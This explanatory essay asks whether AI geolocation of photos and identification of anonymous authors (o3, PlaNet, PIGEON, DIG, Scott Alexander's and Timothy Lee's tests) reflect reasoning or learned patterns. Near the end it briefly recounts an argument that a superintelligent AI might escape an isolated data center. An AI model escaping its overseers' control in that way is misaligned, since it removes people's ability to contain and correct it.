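# Do AI inferences from a single photo or paragraph show reasoning or stored knowledge?

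## What the dispute is about

Large AI models can often infer facts from very little evidence. OpenAI's o3 named the exact California beach in a photo from the journalist Kelsey Piper, according to *Testing AI's GeoGuessr Genius*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 picked Piper as the most likely author of 125 words she had never published, she reported in *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, published in The Argument.

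People disagree about how the models connected the sand and sky in a photo to one stretch of coast, and the turns of phrase in a paragraph to one columnist, when neither the photo nor the paragraph stated the answer. Some observers credit intelligence, arguing that a capable enough mind needs little data because it can reason out the rest. Others credit training. They say the models had already learned, from an enormous stock of photos and text, which features go with which places and which habits of style go with which writers, and only applied what they had learned. A third group doubts that anyone can clearly separate the two.

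The disagreement matters most for questions that no training data covers. These often concern strategic facts, meaning facts that would help an actor prevail over others, such as a rival's secret plans or the likely response to a move that nobody has made before. A model that works out where a photo was taken through a general ability to draw inferences might also be able to work out such facts, but a model that applies regularities from millions of similar photos might not.

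### Why a cue needs a likelihood

All sides can describe the dispute using terms from probability theory. The cue is the photo or paragraph. The prior is how probable a guesser considers each answer before seeing the cue. The likelihood is how probable the cue would be if a given answer were true. Bayes' rule, which goes back to an essay by Thomas Bayes, combines the prior and the likelihood. Under this rule, an answer gains probability to the extent that the cue was more likely if that answer were true than if its rivals were.

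The rule is easiest to use with odds, the probability that an answer is true divided by the probability that it is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) sets out this form, which amounts to:

odds after the cue = odds before the cue × (probability of the cue if the answer is true ÷ probability of the cue if it is false)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. The encyclopedia's example uses American deaths in 2000. About 2.4 million people out of 275 million died, so the odds that a randomly chosen American died that year were about 1 to 114. If the cue is that the person was at least 75, the likelihood ratio is about 10, because people of that age made up 57% of those who died and only 5.6% of those who lived. Multiplying the original odds by this ratio raises them to about 1 to 11, a probability of 8.2%.

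Apart from the cue itself, every number in that calculation came from mortality statistics. Someone who knew the person's age but not whether age is related to dying would have to give the cue the same probability under either answer. The ratio would be 1, and the odds would not change. Even a cue from a sharp photo or a long paragraph is useless without a likelihood linking it to the possible answers.

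The link can also be worked out without a table. Someone who had never seen a mortality statistic could still infer from what they know about the body that older people are more likely to die. So a guesser can either remember a likelihood or derive it, and a good part of the dispute is about how much the models derive.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, has argued that a strong intelligence could extract far more from scant data than people do. In *Inductive Bias*, he shows that what an observer learns from a cue depends on what the observer already believes. In his example, an urn holds ten balls, and the first three drawn are red. An observer who knows that the urn started with five red and five white balls lowers the estimated chance that the next ball is red from 1 in 2 to 2 in 7. A second observer believes that each ball had the same unknown chance of being red, equally likely to be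 anything from zero to one, and raises the estimate from 1 in 2 to 4 in 5. A third knows that a monkey filled the urn with balls that each had an independent 1 in 4 chance of being red, and keeps the estimate at 1 in 4.

Yudkowsky uses "prior" for everything the observer starts with, including the beliefs that link evidence to answers. In the discussion under the essay, he compares sense data to light and this kind of prior to a camera. Most of the information in a picture comes from the light, but a rock in the same light records nothing. Both sides can use the comparison, because the cue does carry the detail, but the observer's ability to interpret it still had to come from somewhere.

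### How much information an answer takes

Information theory measures information in bits. One bit halves the remaining possibilities, or doubles the odds on the right one. Yudkowsky writes in *That Alien Message* that one more bit of observation cannot, on average, rule out more than half of the remaining probability. It also conveys nothing about a quantity if the two are uncorrelated in every world the observer considers probable.

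A guesser who starts with no information needs about 27 bits to narrow the Earth's roughly 149 million square kilometres of land to about one square kilometre, and about 33 bits to pick one person out of 8 billion. Each bit halves the remaining possibilities, so 27 bits divide the land area by about 134 million.

A phone photo of 12 million pixels, at 24 bits per pixel, contains 288 million bits before compression. A paragraph of 125 English words has about 700 characters. A common estimate for English, allowing for its redundancy, is roughly one bit of information per character, so the paragraph contains about 700 bits. That is about twenty times the number needed to single out one human being.

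A photo and a paragraph both contain plenty of information. Most of it concerns details such as the shape of one wave or the subject of one sentence, and has little to do with where the photo was taken or who wrote the paragraph. Knowledge of which features go with which places is scarce.

An invented example shows how much that knowledge can narrow down a location. Suppose a certain pattern of roadside bollard stands in one of every thousand square kilometres of land. A guesser who knows which ones can cut the candidates from 149 million square kilometres to 149,000, a gain of about ten bits, but the same bollard doesn't help a guesser who has never learned where the pattern is found. A second feature, just as rare and spread independently of the bollards, leaves 149 candidates, and a third such feature would usually leave only the right one.

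Clues in real photos overlap. Sand, plants and sky all depend on climate, so the second natural clue in a landscape tends to repeat part of what the first one supplied. But prior knowledge can provide a surprising share of the information needed before the guesser looks at any detail. People take photos where they live and travel, so some places are more likely than others. If half of all photos came from 1% of the land, identifying a spot inside that 1% would take fewer than 22 bits instead of 27. Likewise, a paragraph of English political commentary has far fewer than 8 billion plausible authors. With 50,000 candidates, identifying the author would take about 16 bits instead of 33.

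A large gain from a small cue is also unremarkable in itself. Mark Xu points out that when he tells someone his name, the listener goes from odds of perhaps 1 to 1,000,000 that he is called Mark Xu to odds of at least 20 to 1. That is a likelihood ratio of at least 20 million, or about 24 bits, and the listener needs no special intelligence to get there. The name is such strong evidence because everyone knows that a man with another name would almost never say "Mark Xu" when asked for his own. Similarly, we can't yet judge how clever o3 is from how much it inferred from one photo, because that also depends on how it came to link the details in the photo to its conclusions.

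### Working it out early or late

A guesser can connect cues to answers before or after a question arrives. Most standard algorithms for probabilistic inference do it after, treating each question separately. Gershman and Goodman (2014), in *Amortized Inference in Probabilistic Reasoning*, call these algorithms "memoryless" because answering the same question twice takes them as much computation as answering two different ones. They contrast this with amortized inference, which flexibly reuses earlier inferences to answer new but related questions. The term "amortized" comes from accounting, where a firm spreads the cost of a purchase over the years in which it benefits.

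The first illustration is a well-known picture of black and white blotches. Most people struggle to make out anything at first, but once they have found the dalmatian, they see it immediately on every later viewing. It seems unlikely that the brain repeats the original struggle each time.

They also ran experiments in which subjects read about a hierarchy of military officers whom an enemy was trying to bribe. The general at the top defects with probability 0.5. Each officer below defects with probability 0.7 if his or her superior does, and 0.3 if the superior stays loyal. Subjects judged whether a particular officer would defect, given what some of the others had done. One of the harder questions contained an easier one as a step. For the 73 people who saw the easier question first, their answer to it helped to predict their answer to the harder one, with a correlation of 0.28. There was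 no significant correlation among the 73 who saw the questions in the opposite order. In a second experiment, people who had already answered the easier question answered the harder one faster than a similar question that had no such step to reuse.

The effects are modest and the task is artificial, but they are evidence against the view that people always reason from scratch. Gershman and Goodman also distinguish between storing past inferences and storing copies of past examples, which is easy to overlook in arguments about AI. On their account, memory holds the inferences, and people can combine them with new ones. A system that works this way may therefore be drawing on memory even when a case is new to it.

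In machine learning, amortized inference usually means, more specifically, training a network so that later answers come from a quick learned mapping. Gershman and Goodman built on *Learning Stochastic Inverses* (Stuhlmüller, Taylor and Goodman, 2013), which describes doing computation in advance so that a wide range of later queries can be answered rapidly. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) describes the modern version, in which an "inference network" learns to go straight from data to an approximate answer that would otherwise take a long calculation. The alternative is to run that calculation afresh for each case, for instance by drawing long series of random samples. *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning* (2026) notes that such sampling approaches the exact answer in the long run but is often far too slow to use. The trained network is faster but less exact, and it depends on its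 training having covered the right sort of case.

### What a language model does

A language model is first trained on an enormous amount of writing to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. When a prediction is poor, an algorithm slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set how strongly its internal units affect one another. Through many such adjustments, the model learns to represent patterns at several levels. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that in a model that processes images, early layers may detect edges and simple shapes, while deeper layers combine them into things like faces. To infer where someone took a photo, a task called geolocation, people use vision-language models, which take in images and text and respond in text.

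The report adds an example close to the authorship case. A model trained on enough nineteenth-century Romantic poetry in English can recognize that style in a poem it has never seen, because it has learned what such poems are like. In Bayesian terms, it has learned a likelihood.

Several recent papers put this in mathematical form. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025), a model learns a space of hidden "concepts" during training, and a prompt then evokes some of them according to how probable that prompt would be under each. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) treats a model that picks up a task from a few examples in its prompt as approximating the Bayesian answer in a single forward pass (one run of the input through the network). These are idealized accounts of what training tends toward, and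 nobody has found a table of beaches and their probabilities inside o3. But they make it plausible that a quick answer with no visible working could still come from real inference, most of it done months earlier during training.

The work a model does after a question arrives came to prominence with the chain of thought. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) defines a chain of thought as a series of intermediate reasoning steps. The researchers put a few worked examples in the prompt, so that the model wrote out its own steps before answering. On GSM8K, a set of math word problems, this raised accuracy from 16% to 47%, according to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). The weights were the same in both conditions, so the gain came entirely from what the model did after the question arrived.

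Developers have since built the habit into the models. Ordinary training on text already yields some reasoning ability, according to *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026), and a later stage amplifies it by rewarding the model for answers that a program can check. The resulting "reasoning systems" use extra computing power on intermediate steps before they answer. Test-time reasoning means computation that a model does on a particular question after training, and many models now have a reasoning-effort setting that controls how much they do.

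For a photo of a coast, purely amortized inference goes from pixels to "central California" in one step. With test-time reasoning, the model might list the visible features, name several coasts that fit, consider how each would look in that season, and rule out poor matches. The two overlap, because the model also produces every line of its written reasoning by next-token prediction from trained weights, including a claim such as that Oregon beaches have darker sand.

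### Three claims that get run together

*Testing AI's GeoGuessr Genius* ends with its author somewhat reassured that the model is "just very, very smart", because it seems to rely on cues that people can understand, such as vegetation and the color of water. The author then wonders about one day dismissing such feats as "simple pattern-matching". Each phrase combines claims about three different things, so the two are not simply rival answers to one question.

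One claim concerns how the model produces its answer. It might recall a nearly identical image, apply a learned mapping from features to regions, compare candidates at test time, or combine all of these. Experiments can test these possibilities. If the answer comes from associations learned in training, accuracy should fall for places and authors that the training data barely covers. If it comes from test-time reasoning, accuracy should be higher when the model can reason before answering than when it can't.

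Another dispute is about whether the mechanism deserves the word "intelligence". Accuracy scores can't settle this, because people who agree on every fact about o3 may still use the word differently. The officer experiments count against withholding the word from all amortized inference, because people reuse stored inferences too. We don't usually give doctors less credit because thirty years of practice let them read an X-ray at a glance.

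The claim that matters in practice is a prediction about how well the model will do on questions unlike those it trained on. People often infer this from one of the other two claims, but the inference is weaker than it looks, whether it predicts success or failure. Even if geolocation is entirely pattern-matching, the model won't necessarily fail on new cases, because some patterns are very general. For example, shadows shorten toward the equator even on streets that appear in no training photo, and a model that has learned this pattern can use it there.

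Even a model that reasons at length, and reasons well, needs likelihoods to reason with. A satellite image might show an unusual number of trucks at a rival's depot. The image holds as many bits as any holiday photo, and an analyst, human or artificial, can list every vehicle in it. But to interpret the trucks, the analyst must estimate how probable they would be if the rival were planning an attack and how probable if it were only holding an exercise. If the rival has never attacked anyone, there may be no past cases from which to learn the first probability. A model would then have to estimate it from more general knowledge about armies, budgets and the people who run them. A model that can identify the beach in a holiday photo may or may not be able to do this reliably.

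## The case for stored knowledge

Computers could locate ordinary photos years before any model could write out a chain of thought. This is the best argument that o3 used stored knowledge to name the beach in Kelsey Piper's photo. If a program that can't reason in words can identify a stretch of coast from sand and sky, then identifying it isn't, by itself, a sign of reasoning.

### Finding the nearest match

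*IM2GPS* (Hays and Efros, 2008) was the first modern attempt to locate photos from anywhere on Earth. The program compared each new photo with about 6.5 million Flickr photos whose locations were known. It used six measures of overall appearance to find the closest match, then returned that photo's location.

The program did not try to identify what a photo showed, as its mistakes show. Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon System Estimates Geographic Location of Photos* (2008) reports that the program matched the Sydney Opera House to a hotel in Mississippi and a bridge in London. It matched the Eiffel Tower at dusk to other photos of the Eiffel Tower, but also to the Statue of Liberty at dusk.

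Even so, it placed 16% of more than 200 test photos within 200 kilometers of the right spot, which Carnegie Mellon University described as up to 30 times better than chance. Efros was surprised by how closely the overall similarity of photos matched their geographic closeness. Hays concluded that the visual world is less ambiguous than people might guess. If that is right, what looks like a brilliant inference from a photo works partly because places that look alike are often near each other.

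### Sorting photos into cells

A database search gets slower as the database grows, and it can only return photos the database contains. *PlaNet* (Weyand, Kostrikov and Philbin, 2016) replaced the search with a classifier, a network that sorts photos into a fixed set of categories, here regions of the Earth's surface.

They divided the globe into six large cells, split any cell containing more than 10,000 photos into four, and kept splitting until none was over the limit. Then they discarded every cell with fewer than 50 photos. This left 26,263 cells, which are small in cities, large in sparsely populated areas and absent from most of the ocean.

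Next came training. The researchers labeled each of 91 million photos from the web with the cell in which its GPS tag fell. For each photo, the network turns the pixels into one score per cell, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

probability of cell i = exp(score of cell i) ÷ sum of exp(score) over all cells

The usual penalty in training is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the true cell. The penalty is 4.6 if the network gave the true cell 1%, and 0.7 if it gave 50%. Training adjusts the weights to reduce this penalty. Features such as palm trees and lane markings come to affect the scores only because they helped to predict the cell, not because anyone told the network about them.

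The network runs once for each new photo. It takes in the pixels and outputs 26,263 probabilities, and its guess is the center of the most probable cell. This is an unusually pure case of amortized inference, because training has already combined the prior (where people take photos) and the likelihood (what photos from each place look like) in the weights.

The results can look a lot like o3's. For one photo of a beach, a smaller version of PlaNet correctly gave the highest probability to southern California, and gave some to Mexico and the Mediterranean, where similar beaches exist. For a photo of a fjord, it divided the probability between Norway and New Zealand. The researchers also slid a gray box over photos to see which parts mattered. In a photo of Shanghai, covering the palm trees raised the probability of the right answer, because the network had learned to treat palms, which are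 uncommon there, as evidence against Shanghai.

The whole model takes up 377 megabytes, or about four bytes for each training photo, so it could not have kept copies of them all, even as tiny thumbnails. It may still have memorized some famous views, but most of what it held must have been regularities that many photos share. People who hold the stored-knowledge position therefore only have to claim that a model has seen enough beaches, not that it has seen the one in question.

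PlaNet placed 37.6% of the original IM2GPS test photos within 200 kilometers of their true location, compared with roughly 15% for IM2GPS, though PlaNet had about 14 times as much training data. On 2.3 million Flickr photos with almost no filtering, many of which contained few or no clues, it located 28.4% to within roughly the width of a country.

Weyand and colleagues also entered PlaNet in GeoGuessr, an online game in which players see a Google Street View scene and mark its location on a map. PlaNet won 28 of 50 rounds against ten well-traveled people, with a median error of 1,132 kilometers compared with their 2,321. The players said they had looked at signs, plants, architecture, lane markings and the side of the road that cars drove on. They also used facts that PlaNet had no access to, such as that Street View doesn't cover China. The researchers had expected this knowledge to favor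 the humans. They thought PlaNet won because it was trained on photos from far more places than any person could visit.

There were only fifty rounds, and the players could not pan or zoom. A later system left little doubt that a classifier could beat people.

### Beating a professional

In *PIGEON*, Haas, Skreta and colleagues (2023) at Stanford built a cell classifier for GeoGuessr. They started from CLIP, a network that OpenAI had trained on 400 million captioned images. They trained it further on Street View scenes from 100,000 locations, using four images per location and automatically written captions about things like the climate, the month and the side of the road people drive on. Then they trained a final layer to choose among 2,203 cells whose borders partly follow those of countries and provinces.

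PlaNet's training treated every wrong cell as equally wrong. PIGEON's gives partial credit for near misses, by setting the target for each cell according to distance:

target for cell i = exp(−(distance from the photo to the center of cell i − distance from the photo to the center of the true cell) ÷ 75 km)

The true cell gets a target of 1. A cell whose center is 75 kilometers farther away than the true cell's gets 0.37, and one 300 kilometers farther away gets 0.02. The network therefore learns which places are close together as well as what they look like.

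PIGEON's last step is a lookup similar to IM2GPS. Within the five most probable cells, it finds the training locations whose images are most similar to the new ones and outputs the coordinates of one of them. Without this step, the learned classifier already put 91.1% of guesses in the right country. Adding the lookup raised that share only to 91.8%, though it raised the share within one kilometer from 1.3% to 4.8%. PIGEON is therefore a less extreme case of stored knowledge than it sounds, even though it can only answer with places from its training set.

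On 5,000 locations held out of training, the finished system named the right country 92.0% of the time. It placed 40.4% of its guesses within 25 kilometers, with a median error of 44.4 kilometers. The researchers then entered it in 458 GeoGuessr matches against people who didn't know they were playing a machine. It did better than players in the game's Champion Division, the top 0.01%, even though only its opponents could move around the scene. Only 1.8% of the locations in these matches were within 100 meters of one in its training data. It also won all six games it played against one of the world's top professionals.

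PIGEON gives no written reasons for its answers. When the researchers mapped which parts of an image most affected its output, they found vegetation, road markings, utility poles and signs, which professional players also consider important. Understandable cues like these, which *Testing AI's GeoGuessr Genius* describes as reassuring in o3, therefore don't show that a model has reasoned its way to an answer.

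The same researchers trained a second model, PIGEOTTO, on about 4.5 million photos from Flickr and Wikipedia and none from Street View. This helps address the objection that Street View is a narrow set of images with its own quirks, and that holiday snapshots are harder to place. PIGEOTTO still placed 65.7% of the Street View images in one benchmark within 750 kilometers, against 26.9% for the best earlier system, although most of those places were missing from its training data. Among ordinary photos, it placed one of a person drinking from a red cup to within 13 kilometers, a close-up of leaves to within 671 kilometers, and a night photo with nothing visible but fireworks on the right continent. The researchers picked these examples by hand, and the model also failed on photos such as one of a water bottle, but someone who saw only the successes might well have credited it with remarkable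 powers of deduction.

### The line up to 2026

Models have continued to improve without written reasoning. In November 2026, Wei, Hsu and colleagues presented DIG in *X Marks the Spot*. DIG does not use cells and relies instead on an earlier kind of network that assigns every point on Earth a list of several hundred numbers, with similar lists for places that look alike, even when they are far apart. DIG starts with random numbers and, over 50 steps guided by features of the photo, turns them into a list that could belong to the place shown. A decoder then converts that list into coordinates.

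Running the system again with different random numbers can give a different answer, so repeated runs show how uncertain it is. For a photo of a forest track in Quebec, the answers were mostly in Quebec and southern Scandinavia, which have the same sort of conifer forest.

DIG runs the 50 steps after the photo arrives, so not all of its work happens in training. But none of the steps involves stating or checking a hypothesis. Together, they draw a single sample from a distribution learned in training.

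On OSV-5M, a test of 210,000 street-level photos kept at a distance from the training photos, the most precise version of DIG identified the right country 83.4% of the time, the right region 60.1% and the right city 24.6%. The best earlier system in the comparison scored 82.9%, 55.0% and 23.3%. Another test, Im2GPS3k, uses 2,997 Flickr photos and allows a comparison over ten years:

| System | Within 1 km | Within 25 km | Within 200 km | Within 750 km | Within 2,500 km |
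|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlaNet (2016) | 8.5% | 24.8% | 34.3% | 48.4% | 64.6% |
| PIGEOTTO (2023) | 11.3% | 36.7% | 53.8% | 72.4% | 85.3% |
| DIG (2026) | 21.9% | 48.6% | 60.8% | 75.3% | 87.6% |

On a third test, YFCC4k, DIG placed 59.7% of photos within 25 kilometers of their true location, compared with 23.7% for PIGEOTTO. However, nearly all of those photos were taken within a kilometer of a training photo.

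The gains between 2016 and 2023 came partly from better design and partly from starting with networks like CLIP, which had already learned from hundreds of millions of images what things look like. They did not come from more photos with known locations, since PIGEOTTO used about a twentieth as many as PlaNet. Large vision-language models have had the same kind of general training on a very large scale, so it would be odd if they couldn't locate photos.

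There is some evidence that a general model helps. The GeoRanker system collects candidate places, including three guesses from OpenAI's GPT-4V, and has a vision-language model score each one. On Im2GPS3k it did slightly better than DIG at 200 kilometers and beyond, and combining the two systems improved on GeoRanker alone at every distance. But GeoRanker simply picks the candidate with the highest score and doesn't write out an argument either.

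All this proves that the feat doesn't require reasoning in words, but not that o3 did it without such reasoning. Two people can give the same answer to a multiplication problem when one has memorized it and the other has worked it out. So we have to look at how the chatbots themselves acquired the skill.

### Did OpenAI train o3 on the game?

One explanation is that the models were trained to do this. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On AI Geoguessr* quotes Daniel Kang, who argued that o3's performance shouldn't change anyone's view of AI very much. Kang wrote that specialized systems with enough data have far outperformed humans since about 2016, when DeepMind's AlphaGo beat a champion at Go. The amount of data needed can range from 10,000 examples to billions. The Stanford students had already shown that this could be done for GeoGuessr, and OpenAI had put o3 through reinforcement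 learning, the reward-based stage of training, on an enormous number of tasks. Kang's rule of thumb was that if a task you can think of has an easily verified answer, OpenAI probably trained o3 on it. In that case, o3 should match specialized systems on all such tasks, and its skill at GeoGuessr is unsurprising.

GeoGuessr fits the description very well. Millions of photos come with coordinates, and the game even supplies a reward. Haas and colleagues worked out its scoring rule from recorded games:

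score = 5,000 × exp(−error in km ÷ 1,492.7)

A guess 100 kilometers off earns about 4,680 points, and one 1,000 kilometers off earns about 2,560. A developer could use these scores to train a model without a human judge.

Kang had no inside knowledge of o3's training and argued from what OpenAI would have had reason to do. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, found the argument plausible. He granted that o3 might simply be very good at GeoGuessr because it was trained on the game, with no general intelligence involved. But he pointed out that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did almost as well as OpenAI's reasoning models on a benchmark called DeepGuessr. He expected those two to have had less of the later, reward-based training, and probably not enough to include GeoGuessr. He added that people who knew how o3 was trained were also amazed.

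The DeepGuessr result weakens Kang's claim about special training, if Alexander is right about how OpenAI trained the older models. But it gives little support to the view that o3 succeeds by reasoning. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 don't produce a long chain of thought before they answer, so if they perform nearly as well as models that do, most of the skill must come from something else. The most likely source is ordinary training on images and text, which is still a stored-knowledge explanation, though a broader one than Kang's.

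o3's eagerness to guess locations is further evidence. One internet forum user sent it five landscape photos, each with only the words "This picture was taken". For three of them, o3 treated this as a request to work out the location. The user suspected that OpenAI had trained o3 on the location-guessing game, since it paid so much attention to soil and vegetation.

One of the people who tested the idea got the same three out of five with the same photos, but none after changing the message to "Here is a picture". The original phrase usually comes just before a time or a place, so a model that had learned only to continue text would tend to supply one. GPT-4o mini, which seemed less likely to have had special training, behaved in much the same way. The first user then ran 175 trials on o4-mini, a smaller reasoning model, using seven different prompts, and confirmed that the wording made a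 large difference. The tendency to guess locations could well have come from pretraining, the initial stage of learning to predict text. These tests were small and informal, and they examined what prompts the model to guess, not how well it guesses.

Even if Kang is right about the training, that wouldn't show how o3 finds its answers. Reinforcement learning on photos could strengthen a direct link from features to places, or it could reward the model for comparing candidates carefully. Alexander listed "some kind of transferrable reasoning skill" among the things that make a task worth training on. Kang's argument is stronger as a warning against expecting the same success on other tasks. It explains success on tasks with known answers, and there is no large set of examples with known answers for inferring rivals' secret plans.

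### An unpublished essay about maple syrup

With text, too, a model can get the right answer without giving a usable reason. In his 2026 essay *I don't think we are close to "AI scientists"*, the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee describes a test on his own writing. He used an unpublished piece, commissioned in 2012, about a large theft of Canadian maple syrup. When Lee pasted five paragraphs into ChatGPT in incognito mode, it was unsure who wrote them and suggested Nate Silver or Lee's former colleague Matthew Yglesias. After he added four more paragraphs, it confidently named him.

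When Lee asked why, ChatGPT gave no specific reason and even said that nothing in the text acted "like a fingerprint", such as a recurring phrase or a familiar structure.

The jump between five paragraphs and nine is what we would expect if weak evidence were adding up. The early guesses were not random, since Silver and Yglesias both write explanatory journalism for a similar audience. The first five paragraphs seem to have narrowed the field, and the next four to have singled out one man. A learned mapping from style to author could do this without relying on any one decisive feature, much as PlaNet could combine thousands of small visual cues. It would also give the model little basis for explaining its guess.

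Lee calls this implicit knowledge, meaning things we know but struggle to explain. People have plenty of it, but in Lee's view they keep acquiring it all day as their brains form new connections and hunches, whereas a language model acquires it during training. Its developers then freeze the weights, and its ability to pick up new patterns drops sharply. Lee argues that this is why models recognize only authors whose work was well represented in their training data.

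Lee then turns to scientific research, where he doubts that current designs will soon produce the "automated AI researcher" that OpenAI was aiming for by March 2028. Scientists running experiments look for patterns that nobody has described yet, and they often have a hunch well before they can defend it. A model has only its context window, the limited stretch of text it can work with at once, which had stayed at around a million tokens for leading models. Agents, models that carry out long tasks using software tools, work around this limit by saving notes in files and starting afresh.

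Lee compares the arrangement to filling a job with a different temp each week, who leaves careful notes for the next. That works for a receptionist but not for a job that depends on understanding built up over months. As an intern at Google in 2010, Lee needed weeks of reading before he could write the few lines of code that added a column to a database. Notes can also hold only what their writer can put into words, so any hunch the model couldn't express is lost at the handover.

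Lee considers the obvious reply, that a model reads in seconds what takes a person hours and can go through hundreds of rounds of reading and acting in the time a person takes for one. He accepts that this will let agents make progress on fairly hard problems, but he still expects people to do the "deep thinking" for at least the next few years. In the comments on the essay, one reader linked the argument to the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who criticized the expert systems of the 1980s on the grounds that some skills come only from practice and can't be written down as sentences. Another asked for a testable definition of an automated AI scientist that AI hadn't already met.

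The maple syrup test supports the first part of this argument better than the rest. It is one trial with one author, but it does show a model giving a correct answer without a usable explanation. It can't show that models recognize only well-represented authors, because Lee is one himself and didn't repeat the test with someone whose writing had barely reached the web. It also doesn't show whether a model can form new hunches from material supplied with a question, which researchers have tested directly by giving models patterns that their training didn't contain. Lee writes only that models "seem to lack" this capacity. If he is right, a model reading intercepted messages from an unfamiliar government would have to interpret them with habits it learned from other governments, however many messages it read.

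## The case for reasoning

The case for reasoning rests largely on how o3 uses new information. A user can tell o3, but not PlaNet, that a photo dates from 2008, ask it to look more closely at a license plate, or warn it that a file's GPS coordinates may be false. People who make this case can accept that o3 absorbed an enormous number of regularities in training, but they argue that it also combines those regularities with new facts to reach conclusions it had never stored.

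### Scott Alexander's photos

Kelsey Piper's photo showed Marina State Beach, near Monterey. o3 named the beach but gave a thin explanation, citing tan sand, medium surf, a sparse foredune (the first low ridge of sand behind a beach), a "U.S.-style kite motif" and the gray winter skies of the California coast. Some commenters suspected o3 of cheating, perhaps by reading the photo's metadata (data that cameras often store with a picture, including GPS coordinates), tracing Piper's internet address, or remembering where she lived from earlier chats.

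Alexander tried to rule this out in *Testing AI's GeoGuessr Genius*. He took one picture from Google Street View and the rest from old personal photos that had never been online. He pasted a screenshot of each into Microsoft Paint and saved it again to remove the metadata. He also flipped each image left to right to make it harder to match with Street View. Only one of the places was within a thousand miles of where he was. He used a long prompt that Piper had written for the task.

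| Photo | True location | o3's first guess |
|---|---|---|
| Featureless plain | Near Amistad, on the Texas–New Mexico border | Llano Estacado, Texas and New Mexico |
| Rocks and a flag | Kala Pattar, Nepal | Just north-east of Gorak Shep, Nepal, within 8 km |
| Dorm room | Sonoma State University, California | Ohio State University |
| Close-up of a lawn | Westland, Michigan | Pacific Northwest |
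| Close-up of a river | Mekong at Chiang Saen, Thailand | Ganges near Varanasi, India |
| House with the same lawn | Westland, Michigan | Richfield, Minnesota |

The Llano Estacado covers roughly 480 by 160 kilometers and includes the correct location. When Alexander asked for something more exact, o3 chose a point about 180 kilometers away. It cited the type of grass, the color of the sky and the scarcity of truly flat plains. Alexander thought it had jumped to the region too quickly, on too little evidence. We would expect a jump like that from a learned mapping, with the reasons added afterwards.

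The Nepal guess was far more precise. A circle with a radius of 8 kilometers covers about 200 square kilometers, so o3 had narrowed the world's land area by a factor of about 740,000, or between 19 and 20 bits. The flag was no help in the ordinary sense, because it belonged to a country that Alexander and some friends had made up.

One reader objected that it may have helped in another way. Everest Base Camp, just north-east of Gorak Shep, is an obvious guess for where someone might plant a flag among high, bare rocks. In a follow-up post on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander replied that o3's chain of thought was about the trail to the camp, which passes close to Kala Pattar, not the camp itself. That makes the guess a little better, but it doesn't remove the objection, because a prior that favors places where trekkers take photos would favor the trail too, and could supply many of those 20 bits.

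Alexander then tried similarly vague pictures of other mountains. o3 recognized the upper slopes of Mount Fuji. It mistook a cropped photo of Mount Olympus for a limestone trail in the American Midwest, and its next four guesses were also wrong. When he gave it the whole photo, its first guess was Mont Ventoux in France and its third was Olympus. Readers who repeated the tests with their own photos had mixed results, and o3 seemed to do best at tourist spots.

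o3's mistakes were mostly sensible. It named Ohio State only as a typical large campus, and it dated the dorm photo, which Alexander took around 2005, to between 2000 and 2007, partly because the image was grainy. For the house, it gave a 70% chance to the area around Minneapolis and about 10% to Michigan or Ontario. When Alexander looked up the street it had named, he found that it looked uncannily like his old neighborhood. o3 did worse with the house than with the plain, even though the house photo had far more detail, because thousands of Midwestern streets share those details.

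### The river and the date

Alexander described the river photo as "basically just a brown rectangle". o3 ranked the Ganges first, then the lower Mississippi at about 15%, and then the Huang He (China's Yellow River) and the Mekong at about 10% each. In its chain of thought, it treated the Mekong as less likely because upstream dams now trap silt, which has recently turned the lower river from brown to aquamarine.

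Alexander had taken this photo in 2008, so the objection doesn't apply as it would to a recent one. When he ran the prompt again in a new window, adding only the year, the Mekong moved from fourth place to first among the model's guesses.

If the four rivers were the only candidates, o3's first answer left about 65% for the Ganges. By Bayes' rule, the Mekong could overtake it from 10% only if the year favored the Mekong over the Ganges by a factor of more than 6.5. A correction of that size is reasonable if o3 treated brown water as normal on the Mekong in 2008 but uncommon in later years.

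o3 must have learned about the dams and the silt in training. But few photos of plain brown water can have come with a date and a lesson about dams, so it is hard to see how training could have built a direct link from "brown rectangle, 2008" to "Mekong". It is simpler to suppose that o3 combined a stored fact with a new one.

o3 still chose the wrong part of the river, near Phnom Penh, which Alexander put at over a thousand miles from Chiang Saen. The same explanation fits this error. The year removed an objection to the Mekong as a whole but gave no information about which part of it the photo showed. o3 presumably relied on its prior, and far more people photograph the river at a capital city than at a small town in northern Thailand.

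Alexander ran each version of the test only once, which weakens it. A model's answers vary from run to run, and o3 might have ranked the Mekong first in some runs even without the year. He also couldn't rule out that o3 carried something over from the first window, though o3 didn't mention the earlier attempt in its chain of thought. Twenty runs with no date, twenty with 2008 and twenty with a recent year would show whether the date made the difference.

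### The chimp and the helicopter

Alexander drew a larger argument from these photos. Some writers imagine a superintelligent AI doing things that look like magic, such as escaping from a data center with no outside connection. Skeptics answer that no amount of intelligence can do what is physically impossible. The writers reply that a chimp in a tree feels safe from humans because it can't conceive of ladders, chainsaws or helicopters, and that people may be just as unable to conceive of what a superintelligence would do.

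The skeptics also reply that the step from chimp to human may have been a one-time gain, because humans can imagine things they can't build. We have no starships, but we tell stories about them, so if a smarter being built one, it wouldn't astonish us the way a helicopter would astonish a chimp. But Alexander felt he was in the chimp's position for the first time when he watched o3.

Some people are also very good at the game, which complicates the comparison. Trevor Rainbolt, a GeoGuessr champion who posts videos of his play, has located pictures that show little more than blue sky, although Alexander couldn't tell how selective the clips were. On a benchmark called GeoBench, AI models did about as well as human professionals, and Google's Gemini did better than o3. Alexander responded that Rainbolt may be as far beyond the rest of us as a helicopter engineer is beyond a chimp.

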